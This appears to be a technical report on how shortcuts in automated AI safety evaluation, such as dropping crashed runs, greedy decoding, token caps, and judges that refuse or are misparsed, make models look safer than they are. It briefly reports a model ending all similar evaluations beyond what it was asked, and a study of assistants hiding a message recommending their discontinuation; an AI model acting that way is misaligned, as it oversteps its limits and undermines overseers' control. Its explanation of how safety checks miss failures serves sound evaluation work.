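# Compute-saving shortcuts in automated safety evaluation and the failures they hide

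## How automated safety evaluation works and how a shortcut can hide a failure

Automated safety evaluation tests AI models for unsafe behaviour without having a person read every answer. A program gives the model hundreds or thousands of prompts or tasks, a second program (usually another AI model) grades the responses, and the evaluator reports a rate, such as the share of harmful requests the model carried out. Developers weigh these rates when deciding whether to release a model. Government institutes and academic groups use them to compare models and to see whether a defence works.

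In this report, the *target model* is the model whose safety is being evaluated, an *item* is one test prompt or task, and a *run* is one attempt by the target model at one item. The *judge* is the model, classifier or rule that grades a run, and its decision is the *verdict*. A *failure* is a run in which the target model did the unsafe thing the evaluator was looking for. A crash or a bug is an *error*, not a failure.

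Evaluators are short of money and time. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers describe getting days instead of weeks with a model before its release, often through one rate-limited connection shared with other testers. To save money and time, evaluators drop runs that crash, cut long answers short, test on a subset of the items, use cheap judges for grading and reuse old verdicts. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), tells evaluators to weigh thoroughness against cost, but leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice.

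A shortcut makes the model look safer than it is if the runs it removes are mostly failures. Removing safe and unsafe runs at the same rate only makes the result less precise.

### One run through the pipeline

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) divides the pipeline into three stages: the dataset, the attack algorithm, and the generation and judging of responses. It describes noise and bias entering at each. To follow a single run, we need to divide the stages further, because a run can drop out at several points within a stage. Suppose that, in one test item, a user asks a model with command-line access to write a program that copies the saved passwords off a colleague's laptop.

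The evaluator first chooses the test prompts. Choosing them takes little compute, but it determines how much the later steps need, so the usual shortcut is to test only a subset of the available prompts. Beyer and colleagues list published evaluations that used 40, 50, 100 or 159 prompts, and note that researchers often say little about how they picked them. Many safety tests also run an attack algorithm that rewrites each prompt to get around the model's training. At its default settings, the widely used GCG attack needs 256,000 forward passes through the model for each prompt, so shortening the search is an obvious way to save compute.

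Then the target model generates its answer. Providers charge by the token (a word or a piece of one), so longer answers cost more, and ten attempts cost about ten times as much as one. To limit the cost, evaluators set a maximum length, make a single attempt per item, or do both.

In the password example the model also acts. It writes code, a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) runs it, the output goes back to the model, and the loop repeats with a longer history to read each time. *Risky-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents (models that act through tools), takes about 1,000 runs per agent, averaging 20 turns each. It puts the cost at $50 to $500 per agent, which looks low because its own token counts and prices come to $1,050 for the most expensive one. Capability tests can cost far more. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), the Holistic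 Agent Leaderboard, which compares agents on nine benchmarks, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, and eight attempts at everything would cost roughly $320,000. The expense comes from running many tasks several times each, since even a long run is affordable on its own. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an average of around $10 per run with a limit of 50 million tokens.

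The shortcuts at this stage are caps on turns, tokens, time or spending. *EarlyEval* (2026) also proposes predicting how a run will end instead of finishing it. On two of the leaderboard's benchmarks, environment errors occurred in roughly 40% of runs, and the quickest way to deal with a broken run is to leave it out.

A filter then removes runs that look impossible to grade because the model refused, gave an empty answer or used the wrong format. Each removal saves a call to the judge. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values that models express, excludes refusals and unparseable answers. It also reports how many were excluded and repeats the analysis with the gaps filled in, so readers can see whether the exclusions affected the results.

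Whatever remains goes to the judge, and if the judge is a model, every verdict requires at least one more call. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman et al., 2026) tested six models on harmful prompts in Bangla and had 24,318 responses to grade. Two cheap models each graded every response, for a total of 48,636 gradings. A stronger model graded only the responses on which those two disagreed, so it never checked a response on which both made the same mistake.

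Cheap judges become more attractive as the material to be graded gets longer. On PaperBench, where agents try to replicate machine-learning papers, generating one set of attempts costs about $8,000 and grading it with a small judge costs $1,320. Grading with a stronger judge would cost about $16,600, twice as much as the attempts. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes small, cost-efficient models as the usual safety judges in agent pipelines. Some evaluators skip the judge call and look up an old verdict instead. When Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges on more than five million responses, the choice of judge changed the measured success rates of some attacks by up to 25%.

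The judge replies in text, and a script has to extract the verdict. To save compute, a pipeline may record a reply the script can't parse as no verdict instead of asking the judge again. The share of such replies varies widely between models. In *AMEL* (2026), which studies how earlier messages in a conversation shift models' judgments, the script could not parse 4 of 8,190 replies from DeepSeek V4 Flash and 22.3% of replies from Claude Opus 4.6.

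Last, the pipeline divides the number of failures by the number of runs that have a verdict. It saves compute by not trying to recover the runs without one, and their absence may be hard to notice. Under the *Scoring Policy* of Inspect, a widely used evaluation framework, a run without a verdict does not count in the rate, and the default averaging of repeated attempts can hide that one of them went unscored.

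### What lost runs do to the reported rate

*Coverage* is the share of intended runs that received a verdict and count in the reported rate. The true failure rate across all intended runs is then a weighted average:

true failure rate = coverage × rate among scored runs + (1 − coverage) × rate among lost runs

The evaluator knows the coverage and reports the rate among scored runs, but does not know the rate among lost runs. Survey researchers have long used the same identity for people who do not answer questionnaires. In *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse*, Groves and Couper write that the reported mean minus the full mean equals the share lost multiplied by the difference between the mean for people who answered and the mean for those who did not. If the two groups have the same mean, the missing answers do not bias the average.

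Take 1,000 runs that hold 40 failures, a true rate of 4%, and suppose the pipeline loses 60 of them.

| | Loss unrelated to failure | Loss that takes 30 of the 40 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 94% | 94% |
| Failures among the 60 lost runs | about 2.4 | 30 |
| Failure rate among lost runs | 4% | 50% |
| Failures among the 940 scored runs | about 37.6 | 10 |
| Reported failure rate | 4.0% | 1.1% |

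The figures in the first column vary slightly by chance. Even if five failures are among the lost runs, the reported rate is still 3.7%. In the second column, the evaluator reports about a quarter of the true rate, although coverage is the same.

High coverage protects safety evaluations much less than it protects the surveys that Groves and Couper discuss, because failures are often rare. In one of their examples, people who answer the survey spend an average of $201 on clothes, and people who don't answer spend an average of $501. With 5% nonresponse, the reported mean is only $15 too low, or about 7%. With 40% nonresponse, it is $120 too low. In a safety evaluation, the lost runs can contain every failure once their share of all runs is as large as the true failure rate. If one run in a thousand is a failure, the reported failure rate can be zero even with 99.9% coverage.

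Statisticians classify missing data by what affects the chance that a value is lost. The categories go back to Rubin (1976), who worked out in *Inference and Missing Data* when an analyst may ignore the process that made data go missing. Van Buuren's *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains them with a weighing scale. If the battery dies, every reading has the same chance of being absent, and the data are missing *completely at random*. If the scale misses more readings on a soft floor than on a hard one, and the analyst has recorded the floor type, the data are missing *at random*. The name is unfortunate, since the chance of loss does vary, but only with something the analyst knows. If the scale fails more often under heavy objects, the data are missing *not at random*, because the chance of loss depends on the unrecorded weight.

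Each of these has a counterpart in an evaluation pipeline. The dead battery corresponds to an API outage that kills runs regardless of content. The soft floor corresponds to time-outs that hit long tasks more often, provided that safe and unsafe runs time out equally often among tasks of the same length. The evaluator can then calculate the rate of unsafe runs for each length separately and weight it by the number of runs planned at that length. The scale that gives out under heavy objects corresponds to a judge that refuses to grade the most harmful answers, and weighting by length or topic won't reliably correct for that. *Informative loss* is loss that is related to what the target model did, so that the remaining runs are not representative.

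The scored runs alone cannot show which case applies. *AMEL* found no significant difference in Claude Opus 4.6's unparseable replies between experimental conditions and treated the lost verdicts as roughly missing at random. This check is sensible, but it only compares conditions with one another, so it cannot show that the unparsed verdicts resembled the parsed ones. The study therefore also replaced every missing verdict with the answer most damaging to its result, to bound how much the missing verdicts could change that result.

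Survey researchers can't look up the answers of people who never responded, but evaluators can usually read the transcript of a run that dropped out at the filter, the judge or the parser, if they kept it. NAAIMES recommends keeping full logs of both the target model and the judge. Reading ten randomly chosen lost runs from the second column of the table would turn up about five failures.

### Noise, bias and outcomes that cannot appear

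Some shortcuts, such as testing on a random subset of prompts, only add noise. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. The error can go either way, and it shrinks as the evaluator adds prompts. It also may not matter much, since Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that 50 prompts were enough to demonstrate an attack with a very high success rate.

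Other shortcuts push the result in a direction that the evaluator can work out beforehand, and adding more runs of the same kind does not help. A token cap on a test of dangerous capabilities is one. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest and hardest tasks first. Around 8% of the tasks in the institute's suite of narrow cyber tasks fell only once the budget reached 10 million tokens or more. If the score is still rising at the cap, it is a lower bound. A reader who knows about the cap can still use such a score as evidence that a model is dangerous, but it is weak evidence that a model is safe. (Some biases have no obvious direction. The disagreement between judges varied with the attack and the target model, and it takes human grading to find out which judge was closer to the truth.)

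The third effect is that an outcome can be *excluded by construction*, meaning that the pipeline's own rules prevent it from ever appearing in the result. Greedy decoding can do this. Language models normally pick each token partly at random, in proportion to its probability, but under greedy decoding the model always takes the most probable one, so tests take little compute to repeat. Suppose the target model writes the password-stealing program in 5 of every 100 ordinary attempts, while its most probable tokens lead to a refusal. A greedy test then gives the same refusal however many times the evaluator repeats it, and the program cannot appear. Beyer and colleagues described greedy decoding as the dominant setup in jailbreak research, and warned that models which look robust under it may still produce harmful content a significant fraction of the time in ordinary use. In practice the exclusion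 can be slightly incomplete, since NAAIMES notes that outputs vary a little even with the randomness set to zero, for instance because of how providers batch requests.

Measuring coverage doesn't help find this failure. Every greedy run can receive a verdict, so coverage is 100% and the identity holds, but only for greedy runs. The attempts that would have contained the failure were never among the intended runs. Someone has to go through the pipeline's rules and ask which outcomes could get past them to notice that these attempts are missing.

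A token cap lowers the score on a benchmark as a whole, but it can make a single hard item impossible to complete. With a budget of less than 30 million tokens, no model that AISI tested could complete "The Last Ones", a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

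## Runs that end in an error

When a run breaks partway through, continuing the evaluation without it uses the least compute. Whether this hides failures depends on why the run broke and how the evaluation software handles the missing result. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework, is a useful example because the institute documents the rules in detail and a single setting can change the reported score.

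### What Inspect does with a broken run

Grading in Inspect can end in three ways. Usually the judge reaches a verdict, and the run counts in the reported rate. Sometimes an API call, a container or the scoring code breaks. The software then raises an error, and the run gets no score. It can also happen that grading finishes normally but yields no verdict, for instance because the script can't find a grade in the judge model's reply. Inspect stores that run as unscored and leaves it out of the rate. (If the target model is the one that ignores the requested format, Inspect's standard answer-extracting scorers mark the answer incorrect, and the run stays in.)

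The documentation gives an example with four runs. The target model's answer is correct in the first and incorrect in the second. In the third, the scoring code breaks, and in the fourth, the script can't parse the judge's reply. Only two runs have a verdict, so the reported accuracy is 1/2, although the accuracy over all four could be as low as 1/4 or as high as 3/4. If the third run had instead broken while the target model was still working, and the evaluator had turned on `score_on_error`, Inspect would have graded the model's partial work. If the judge had marked that work incorrect, the run would have counted and the accuracy would have been 1/3. In a test where a correct answer means breaking into a server, the setting would therefore have made the model look less dangerous.

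By default, Inspect's `fail_on_error` setting aborts the whole evaluation at the first error, so an evaluator can't lose an errored run without noticing. That is impractical with thousands of agent runs, so evaluators can set Inspect to tolerate a certain number or share of errors, or to continue regardless. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* gives 10% as an example tolerance, and suggests that an evaluator might allow errors during development but none in production. Inspect prints a warning about the errored runs and calculates the rate from the others. A 10% tolerance would allow the losses in the earlier table, where 60 of the 1,000 runs were lost and those 60 contained 30 of the 40 failures.

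Unscored runs are easier to overlook. When each item has several attempts, Inspect by default averages the attempts first and counts the unscored items afterwards. An item with one correct attempt and one unscored attempt averages to 1.0, and Inspect reports one scored item and no unscored ones. If 100 items have five attempts each and one attempt at every item goes unscored, a fifth of the verdicts are missing, but the unscored count is zero. If the target model wrote the malware in an item's unscored attempt and refused in the other four, the result treats that item as perfectly safe. The log still holds the original mark for each attempt, so an evaluator can measure coverage by counting the unscored attempts there and adding the errored runs, which Inspect records separately.

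### What a retry can and cannot restore

The third setting, `retry_on_error`, restarts a failed run up to a number of times the evaluator chooses. This works well for network outages, but UK AISI warns that it can shift the results. If a bug in the agent occurs only on certain inputs, the agent gets more attempts at those inputs and may succeed at them more often. The institute recommends checking whether the results of retried runs differ significantly from those of other runs.

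In a safety evaluation, this check can miss the problem. Suppose the target model does something harmful in 10% of its attempts at an item, and half of those harmful attempts crash the sandbox. Out of 100 runs, five crash and five of the remaining 95 contain a failure. An evaluator who drops the crashed runs reports a failure rate of 5.3% with 95% coverage. An evaluator who retries every crash until a run finishes also reports about 5.3%, because each retry is a new attempt and only attempts that don't crash are kept. Retrying raises coverage to 100% but doesn't recover the missing failures. Comparing the retried runs with the others doesn't reveal the problem either, because both groups have the same failure rate. If every harmful attempt crashed the sandbox, both evaluators would report a failure rate of zero.

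The useful evidence is in the first attempts, and an evaluator can read the errors that caused a retry in Inspect's `error_retries` field before trusting the final rate. Checking which component failed also helps, because an API error on the judge's side can make Inspect rerun the whole item, including the target model's answer. A harmful answer that the judge's provider rejected may then be replaced by a harmless one.

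Some agent runs hang every time. The evaluator kills the process, Inspect starts the same runs again, and they hang again. To end this, the evaluator can have Inspect record the unfinished runs as errors and close the log. Once every expected run has either finished or been recorded as an error, the log has the status "success", and nothing reruns the errored runs unless someone requests it. UK AISI provides a second option that limits the number of unfinished runs, to stop people from closing a log after something like a provider outage. The limit is a sensible guard against losing many runs, but it still allows a few to be dropped, and runs that always hang are unlikely to be a random sample.

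### When an error depends on what the model did

The clearest example of informative loss is a harmful action that destroys the test environment. If a target model runs a command that kills its own container, the scoring script can't check the container for evidence and raises an error. The run then ends without a verdict because of the action the evaluator wanted to detect. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) shows that the handling of dead containers is still changing. Since August 2026, Inspect has recognised containers that die mid-command as sandbox failures and logged their state and recent output, which should help evaluators find out what killed them.

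Models sometimes take actions of this kind. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic describes a researcher asking an earlier version of the model to end one evaluation that had stopped producing useful results. The model ended all similar evaluations that any user was running, despite specific warnings to be careful. Anthropic classes this as reckless behaviour. The researcher was not testing for recklessness, but the same action inside a test could break the runs meant to record it.

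Errors can also be related to a run's outcome when the model does nothing to cause them. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, point out that errors may strike API calls at random while the number of turns in a run is correlated with its outcome. Suppose each call has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending the run. A run with 20 calls then has a 98% chance of finishing, and a run with 200 calls has an 82% chance. If harmful runs take 200 calls and safe ones take 20, a true failure rate of 10% appears as 8.5% among the runs that finish. If the lengths are reversed, it appears as 11.7%. Both distortions are modest, but they grow with the length of the runs.

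AI providers also put filters around their models, and these report blocks in different ways. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service answers a prompt it considers unsafe with the error code "400 Bad Request". Anthropic's models return a normal response with a refusal marker, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. In an evaluation, the Azure error can appear as a broken API call and drop out of the rate, while the marked refusal stays in. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that Inspect by default passes a marked refusal on to scoring, where it typically gets zero and looks the same as an inability to do the task. Evaluators can turn on `fail_on_refusal` to make marked refusals raise errors instead.

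In a release between late August and early October 2026, UK AISI changed Inspect so that some of OpenAI's content-policy blocks produce a marked response instead of failing the run. An evaluator who repeats an old test after updating the software could therefore see a different rate even if neither the target model nor its filter has changed.

As evaluators fix their infrastructure, the remaining errors may depend more on the model. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, had fewer time-outs and errors in version 4.0 than in 3.0 after its developers recalibrated the time, processing power and memory for each task. The remaining errors are largely refusals and answers that exceeded the token limit, so they are unlikely to be random.

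### Dropping errored runs, or counting them as safe or unsafe

An evaluator who can't recover an errored run has to drop it, count it as safe or count it as a failure. In a test of dangerous capabilities, a failure means that the model solved the task.

| Treatment of errored runs | Effect on a harm rate | Effect on a dangerous-capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | Too low if harmful runs break more often than safe ones, too high if they break less often | Too low if successful attempts break more often, too high if unsuccessful ones do |
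| Count them as safe | Too low, unless no errored run was harmful | Too low, unless every errored run would have been unsuccessful |
| Count them as failures | Too high, unless every errored run was harmful | Too high, unless every errored run would have succeeded |

In the earlier example of 1,000 runs, the true failure rate was 4.0%, and dropping the lost runs gave 1.1%. Counting the lost runs as safe gives 1.0%, and counting them as failures gives 7.0%. If the other verdicts are right, the true rate always lies between these last two figures, which differ by the share of runs lost, here six percentage points. A range that wide is of little use for estimating the rate of a failure that occurs in one run in a thousand.

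Many benchmarks give a broken or empty run zero points. This is strict in an ordinary capability test, where a developer gains nothing from a crash, but lenient in a test of dangerous capabilities, where a zero makes the model look safer. Inspect treats runs that reach a time, message or token limit similarly. UK AISI's *Errors and Limits* explains that these runs are not errors and that Inspect scores whatever they have produced, nearly always as incorrect.

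The meaning of a zero also depends on the scale. DataRobot's benchmark for refusals gives 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, so scoring an errored run as 0 would count against the model. Its gateway filter sometimes rejects an adversarial prompt with a 400 error, which DataRobot attributes to the judge's side, and the benchmark marks those runs inconclusive. This avoids penalizing the target model for the filter's rejections. However, a content filter presumably rejects the most blatantly harmful prompts most often, and a model may behave differently on those than on the rest.

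LALA, a benchmark of linguistic and literary analysis, shows that the way failed responses are scored can reverse the order of two models. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) gave zero to every blank or failed response in its main results. In one part of the study, 17 models answered reworded versions of 222 questions, and 860 of the 36,227 responses (2.4%) failed. Of those failures, 757 came from one model, Ministral 3 14B Reasoning, which produced no readable answer to more than a third of its prompts. With the zeros included, it scored 19.3%, while Ministral 3 14B Instruct scored 27.9%. When Foster and colleagues left out the failed responses and the 23 questions to which Reasoning had given no usable answer, Reasoning scored 29.8% and Instruct scored 28.3% on the same remaining questions.

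Which order is right depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone choosing a model for daily use should care that it often returns nothing readable. Someone asking what the model can do should give the second comparison more weight, but not full weight, because leaving out questions can change the test's difficulty. Instruct's scores imply that it scored about 24% on the 23 omitted questions, so they were probably a little harder than average. Foster and colleagues published both calculations, so readers can see the reversal. In the separate part of the study that human experts graded, only 41 of 4,012 responses were blank, and leaving out every question with a blank changed no model's score by more than 1.3 percentage points.

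All 47 of Claude Fable 5's failures on the reworded questions came from content filtering, even though the questions were about language and literature. The filter had a much larger effect on science questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports two scores that the testing company Vals AI published for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% when a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the blocked questions, and 55.56% when Vals AI counted every block as a wrong answer. The same difference in scoring shifted the company's overall index by about 0.2 points, so the effect was barely visible in the average.

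Neither GPQA score gives someone assessing danger a measure of Fable 5's own knowledge. The higher score includes another model's answers, and the lower one counts blocked questions as ones the model couldn't answer. The lower score describes what a customer would get through the API without the fallback, but it is a much weaker guide to what an attacker could get after bypassing the filter.

### How one study checked its lost runs

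*Propensity Inference*, by Järviniemi and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, measured how often models take actions that humans would disapprove of, such as an assistant hiding a message that recommends discontinuing it. The researchers used Inspect to collect more than 600,000 runs from 23 models. Around 6% of the runs failed to complete, and the researchers had to decide whether the missing runs mattered. A further 1% failed at first but succeeded after an automatic retry.

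The researchers scanned the recorded error messages and found that over 95% of the errors came from external infrastructure, such as the step that fetches the key for a model's API. The errors also came in bursts, with every new run failing for a short period before the errors stopped completely. They concluded that most of the lost runs had failed at the start, before the target model had generated anything, so the model's behavior can't have caused those failures.

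This is good evidence, and it was easy to obtain. The timing is the most persuasive part, because crashes caused by a model's actions should occur whenever a run reaches such an action, and so be scattered over the whole period of data collection. The conclusion about when the runs broke is still an inference from messages and timing. Counting how many errored runs contain any model output would test it directly.

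The check leaves less than 5% of the errors unexplained, or under 0.3% of all runs. The judge found disapproved behaviour in 21% of the completed runs, so the overall rate would barely change even if every unexplained error had hidden a case. Results of zero are more sensitive to missing runs. GPT-5, for example, showed no disapproved behaviour in ten of the eleven test environments, and one of those zeros is based on 793 runs. If 0.3% of the runs there broke for unexplained reasons, two or three runs would be missing, and a single case among them would make the rate nonzero. Järviniemi and colleagues don't rely on those zeros, because their study compares how behaviour changes between conditions. Anyone who wants to cite one as evidence that GPT-5 is safe should first read the errored runs from that environment.

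### Items left out before the first run

Infrastructure problems can also remove items before any run starts. Cybench is a public set of 40 hacking challenges from four competitions. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports results on 35 of them and gives "infrastructural constraints" as the reason. The model solved all 35 in each of ten attempts, for a reported score of 100%.

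The other five challenges have no errored runs to retry or score, so no error setting can recover them. Coverage is 100% if the evaluator counts the 350 attempts on the chosen challenges as the intended runs, and 87.5% if the evaluator intended to run the whole benchmark ten times. The selection itself excludes any success or failure on those five challenges.

Leaving out five challenges matters little for Mythos Preview. Its score on all 40 would be between 87.5% and 100%, and Anthropic already considered Cybench too easy to be informative about current models. The omission could matter more for a weaker model. One that solved 14 of the 35 would score 40%, but its score on all 40 could be anywhere from 35% to 47.5%. A challenge that is hard to host, perhaps because it needs several machines or unusual software, may also be hard to solve. Leaving it out would then make the model look more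 capable than it is. Naming the missing challenges would let readers check how other models did on them.

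## Verdicts lost when a judge refuses or cannot be parsed

A run can finish without an error and still drop out of the result during grading. The judge may decline to grade the answer, or it may give a verdict that the script can't find or misreads. Inspect marks a run without a verdict as unscored, but an evaluator's own grading script may not track how many runs lack one.

### Two questions that Claude would not grade

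In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) trained and tested a small language model for Brazilian Portuguese. One test was MT-Bench-PT, in which a judge model, in this case Claude, scores answers from 1 to 10 in nine categories. The safety category had six items, and on two of them Claude refused to score any of the six models compared, whatever they had answered. The safety average therefore covered only four items, but the original report did not mention this. The researchers then searched their eight earlier grading files and found the same refusal in all of them.

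No step in the pipeline treated the refusal as a problem, so nothing raised an alarm. The script sends the question and the answer to Claude, and a safety filter on Anthropic's side declines the request. The API then returns a normal response with a refusal marker and often no text, as it does when the filter blocks a target model. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that monitoring built only on error rates won't reveal these refusals. Even in a batch job, a refused request comes back as "succeeded", so the script has no error to count or retry. It finds no score in the response, the averaging code uses the scores that exist, and the report prints a mean without showing whether it came from four scores or six.

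The gap would not have shown up in a comparison between the models, because all six lost the same two items, or in a comparison between the new report and the old ones, because the old ones had the same gap.

A model could have answered both questions with complete instructions for causing harm without changing its safety score, because the scoring method excluded those failures.

The finding has little effect on the main safety result, which came from a separate test of 218 harmful requests, scored by a keyword rule instead of Claude. In that test, the final Manacá model refused 97.2% of the requests and a rival, Tucano2-qwen, refused 70.6%. On the four graded MT-Bench-PT items, Tucano2-qwen scored higher, with 9.75 to Manacá's 9.00. Menezes and colleagues point out that four items are too few to distinguish these scores, and that the judge was rating the quality of a refusal, not how often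 the model refused. Depending on the two missing grades, Manacá's average over all six items could be anywhere from 6.3 to 9.3.

The researchers changed their reporting code to print the number of graded items beside each average and to count the judge's refusals for each model. The averages did not change. Readers can now see that two items are missing, but not how the models did on them.

### Why harmful answers are more likely to go ungraded

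A provider's safety filter screens for much the same material as a safety evaluator does. Anthropic's listed categories include cyber harm, such as malware, and biological harm, such as dangerous lab methods. A request to grade an answer about malware contains the user's question and, if the target model complied, the malware itself, either of which could trigger the filter.

If the question alone makes the judge refuse, as apparently happened with Manacá, no model gets a verdict on that item. The models can still be compared on the remaining items, but the test no longer covers some of the most sensitive questions.

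The result is worse if the answer sets off the filter, because the judge then grades the target model's refusals but not its harmful answers. If the filter blocked every harmful answer, the reported failure rate would be zero. Menezes and colleagues observed only judge refusals that did not depend on the answer. To look for refusals that do, an evaluator would have to read the ungraded answers and count the judge's refusals separately for safe and harmful ones.

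Asking the judge to quote the harmful passage before giving its verdict could make this worse. According to Anthropic, a refusal can also arrive partway through a reply, and the user should then discard the partial text. The filter may therefore cut off the reply before the verdict only when there is something harmful to quote.

Counting every refusal by the judge as a failure of the target model would be too harsh. Anthropic says that benign cybersecurity and life-science work can also trigger its filters. Some of its models also refuse requests to write out their internal reasoning. An evaluator might well prompt this kind of refusal by including a "reasoning" field in the judge's answer format, but can distinguish it from a block over malware by logging the refusal category.

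### When the wording decides which items get a verdict

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) asked 25 judge models to decide the same items under two wordings of the same instruction. In one of the four tasks, the judge read a query about Covid-19 and picked the more relevant of two passages. Given identical prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined about a quarter of these requests, Claude Opus 4.7 declined 5.1% and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none. The task used medical material rather than harmful requests, so a judge's refusals can also be a problem outside safety testing.

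Out of 1,000 calls, Sonnet returned 583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 replies that the script could not parse. A script that counted refusals as unparseable replies would report that Sonnet failed to follow the answer format 41.7% of the time. Among the calls it did not refuse, the failure rate was still a poor 22.4%. Separating the two requires checking for each provider's refusal marker. Anthropic uses "refusal", services that follow OpenAI's format use "content_filter", and Google uses "SAFETY" or "RECITATION". A script that recognises only Anthropic's marker would show a refusal rate of zero for the other providers.

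Rewording the judge's instruction can change which items get a verdict. The judge and any filter in front of it receive the instruction together with the material, so a different wording can presumably cause a borderline request to be refused. The wording can also affect whether the script can parse the reply. Sonnet's replies were unparseable 32.7% of the time on one side of the comparison and 12.2% on the other. Part of the difference may be because some versions of the instruction did not tell the judge to answer with only a single letter.

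Comparing an old and a new judge prompt only on answers that received a verdict under both can hide a change in the results, because the prompt affects which answers receive a verdict. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are harmful. Under the old prompt, the judge grades all 100 correctly, and the failure rate is 20%. Under the new prompt, it refuses to grade ten of the harmful answers and grades the other 90 correctly. On the 90 answers with two verdicts, the judge finds ten failures under each prompt, or 11%. The comparison therefore shows no difference, even though half of the failures are missing from the new prompt's results.

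Statisticians call this selection on a post-treatment variable, meaning that the evaluator chooses which cases to compare using something the change itself affected. Counting a refusal as a third kind of verdict doesn't solve the problem in a study of consistency, because a judge that refused every case would agree with itself perfectly.

Bellibatlu and colleagues checked whether the refusals explained the differences between the three Claude judges by keeping only the 187 of 250 items that all three had answered under both wordings. Each judge's estimate changed by less than 0.01. This is good evidence about the differences on the shared items, but not about what Sonnet would have decided on the items it refused. Depending on those missing verdicts, Sonnet's agreement between the two wordings could be anywhere from 49% to 75%.

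### Whether a retry or a second judge recovers the verdict

Running the judge again is the obvious response to a lost verdict, but it often doesn't help. Anthropic says that resending a refused request to the same model usually leads to another refusal. Rerunning the judge is still safer than rerunning the target model, because the answer under test stays the same.

Unparseable replies can be just as persistent. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) tested judges on the answers of an AI dental hygiene coach. With randomness set to zero, rerunning the missing items on the local judges produced the same missing outputs. The losses were not random. One judge, Qwen3.8-27, failed to produce 54 of 8,400 scores, and 25 of those were for one of the seven metrics. Another judge's missing scores clustered in longer prompts. Qwen's missing scores were 0.6% of the total, but an evaluator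 who keeps only fully graded answers would lose 4.4% of the answers.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* allowed up to two retries when the script could not extract a verdict. Even so, Gemini 3 Flash left 55 of 300 items without a usable baseline. On the remaining items, 153 of 735 comparisons between equivalent wordings of the safety policy had an unparseable reply. Among the readable comparisons, rewording the policy changed 7.6% of verdicts beyond the judge's ordinary variation. The figure rises to 26.6% if every unparseable reply counts as a changed verdict. Gemini's API accepted the structured output setting, which is meant to force answers into a fixed format, but still returned ordinary prose.

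A second judge has a better chance of returning a verdict. Haiku refused none of the prompts that Sonnet declined. Anthropic's API can automatically pass a refused request to another Claude model, but some refusal categories have no recommended fallback model, and those refusals stand. If the fallback model has reached its rate limit, the API returns the earlier refusal, so a large evaluation could lose verdicts by sending requests too fast. If every model declines, the API returns the last refusal as a normal response, and a script that doesn't check for refusals will miss it.

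Even when the second judge answers, its verdicts may not be comparable with the first judge's. The second judge can be a less capable model, and it grades only the answers that the first judge refused to grade. If it is more lenient, the reported failure rate for the most sensitive material falls, while coverage rises to 100%. An evaluator can check for this by having the second judge also grade a sample of the answers that the first judge graded.

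Adding more judges probably helps less than it would if they failed independently. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a study by Guneet Kohli in which nine judges from seven model families gave about as much independent information as two. Kohli's result is about wrong verdicts, not refusals, but companies' filters may well overlap too, since they look for similar harms.

Menezes and colleagues wanted to check their results with a judge from another model family but lacked the API budget. Filling the gap in the safety category would have cost much less than a full second grading. Only twelve grades were missing, two for each of six models, and a person could have read those answers.

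### Verdicts that the script misreads

In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), Aamir and Bin Adil studied how often small models abandon a correct answer when the user objects. Their judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled each answer CORRECT, INCORRECT, RETRACTED or UNCLEAR. The script first checked whether the judge's reply contained the string CORRECT. Since INCORRECT also contains that string, the script recorded every wrong answer as right. The first graded run showed 190 correct answers, ten retracted and none incorrect, for an initial accuracy of 100%.

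The researchers had already read transcripts with wrong answers in them, so they knew that a count of zero was impossible. They wanted to measure how often a model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one, but this script could never detect a switch. They repaired it by matching whole words and looking for INCORRECT first. In the main study, which used the repaired script, the same model switched in 41.8% of the cases where it had started with a correct answer. Aamir and Bin Adil had stored the transcripts, so they only had to repeat the grading, which took about 1,000 judge calls per model and a few minutes.

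Safety evaluations have the same problem because UNSAFE contains SAFE. A script that searches for SAFE first will count every UNSAFE verdict as safe and report a failure rate of zero for any model, with no verdicts missing. *Context Over Content* (2026), which studies whether judges become more lenient when told the consequences of their verdicts, avoids this by searching for UNSAFE first. If that search finds nothing, its script tries looser patterns, then a numeric score, and finally passes the reply to GPT-4o-mini. The script extracted a label from all 18,240 replies.

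Labeling every judge reply is better than dropping refusals and replies that are hard to parse, but some of the labels can still be wrong. For example, a script that searches the whole reply for "unsafe" could count "I can't assess unsafe content" as a verdict against the target model.

Evaluators can avoid calling a judge by searching the target model's answer for a string, but this has a similar weakness. Aamir and Bin Adil give the example "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus", which contains the correct answer, Mars, but abandons it. Compared with their judge, string matching underestimated the two models' rates of giving in by about 18 and 24 percentage points.

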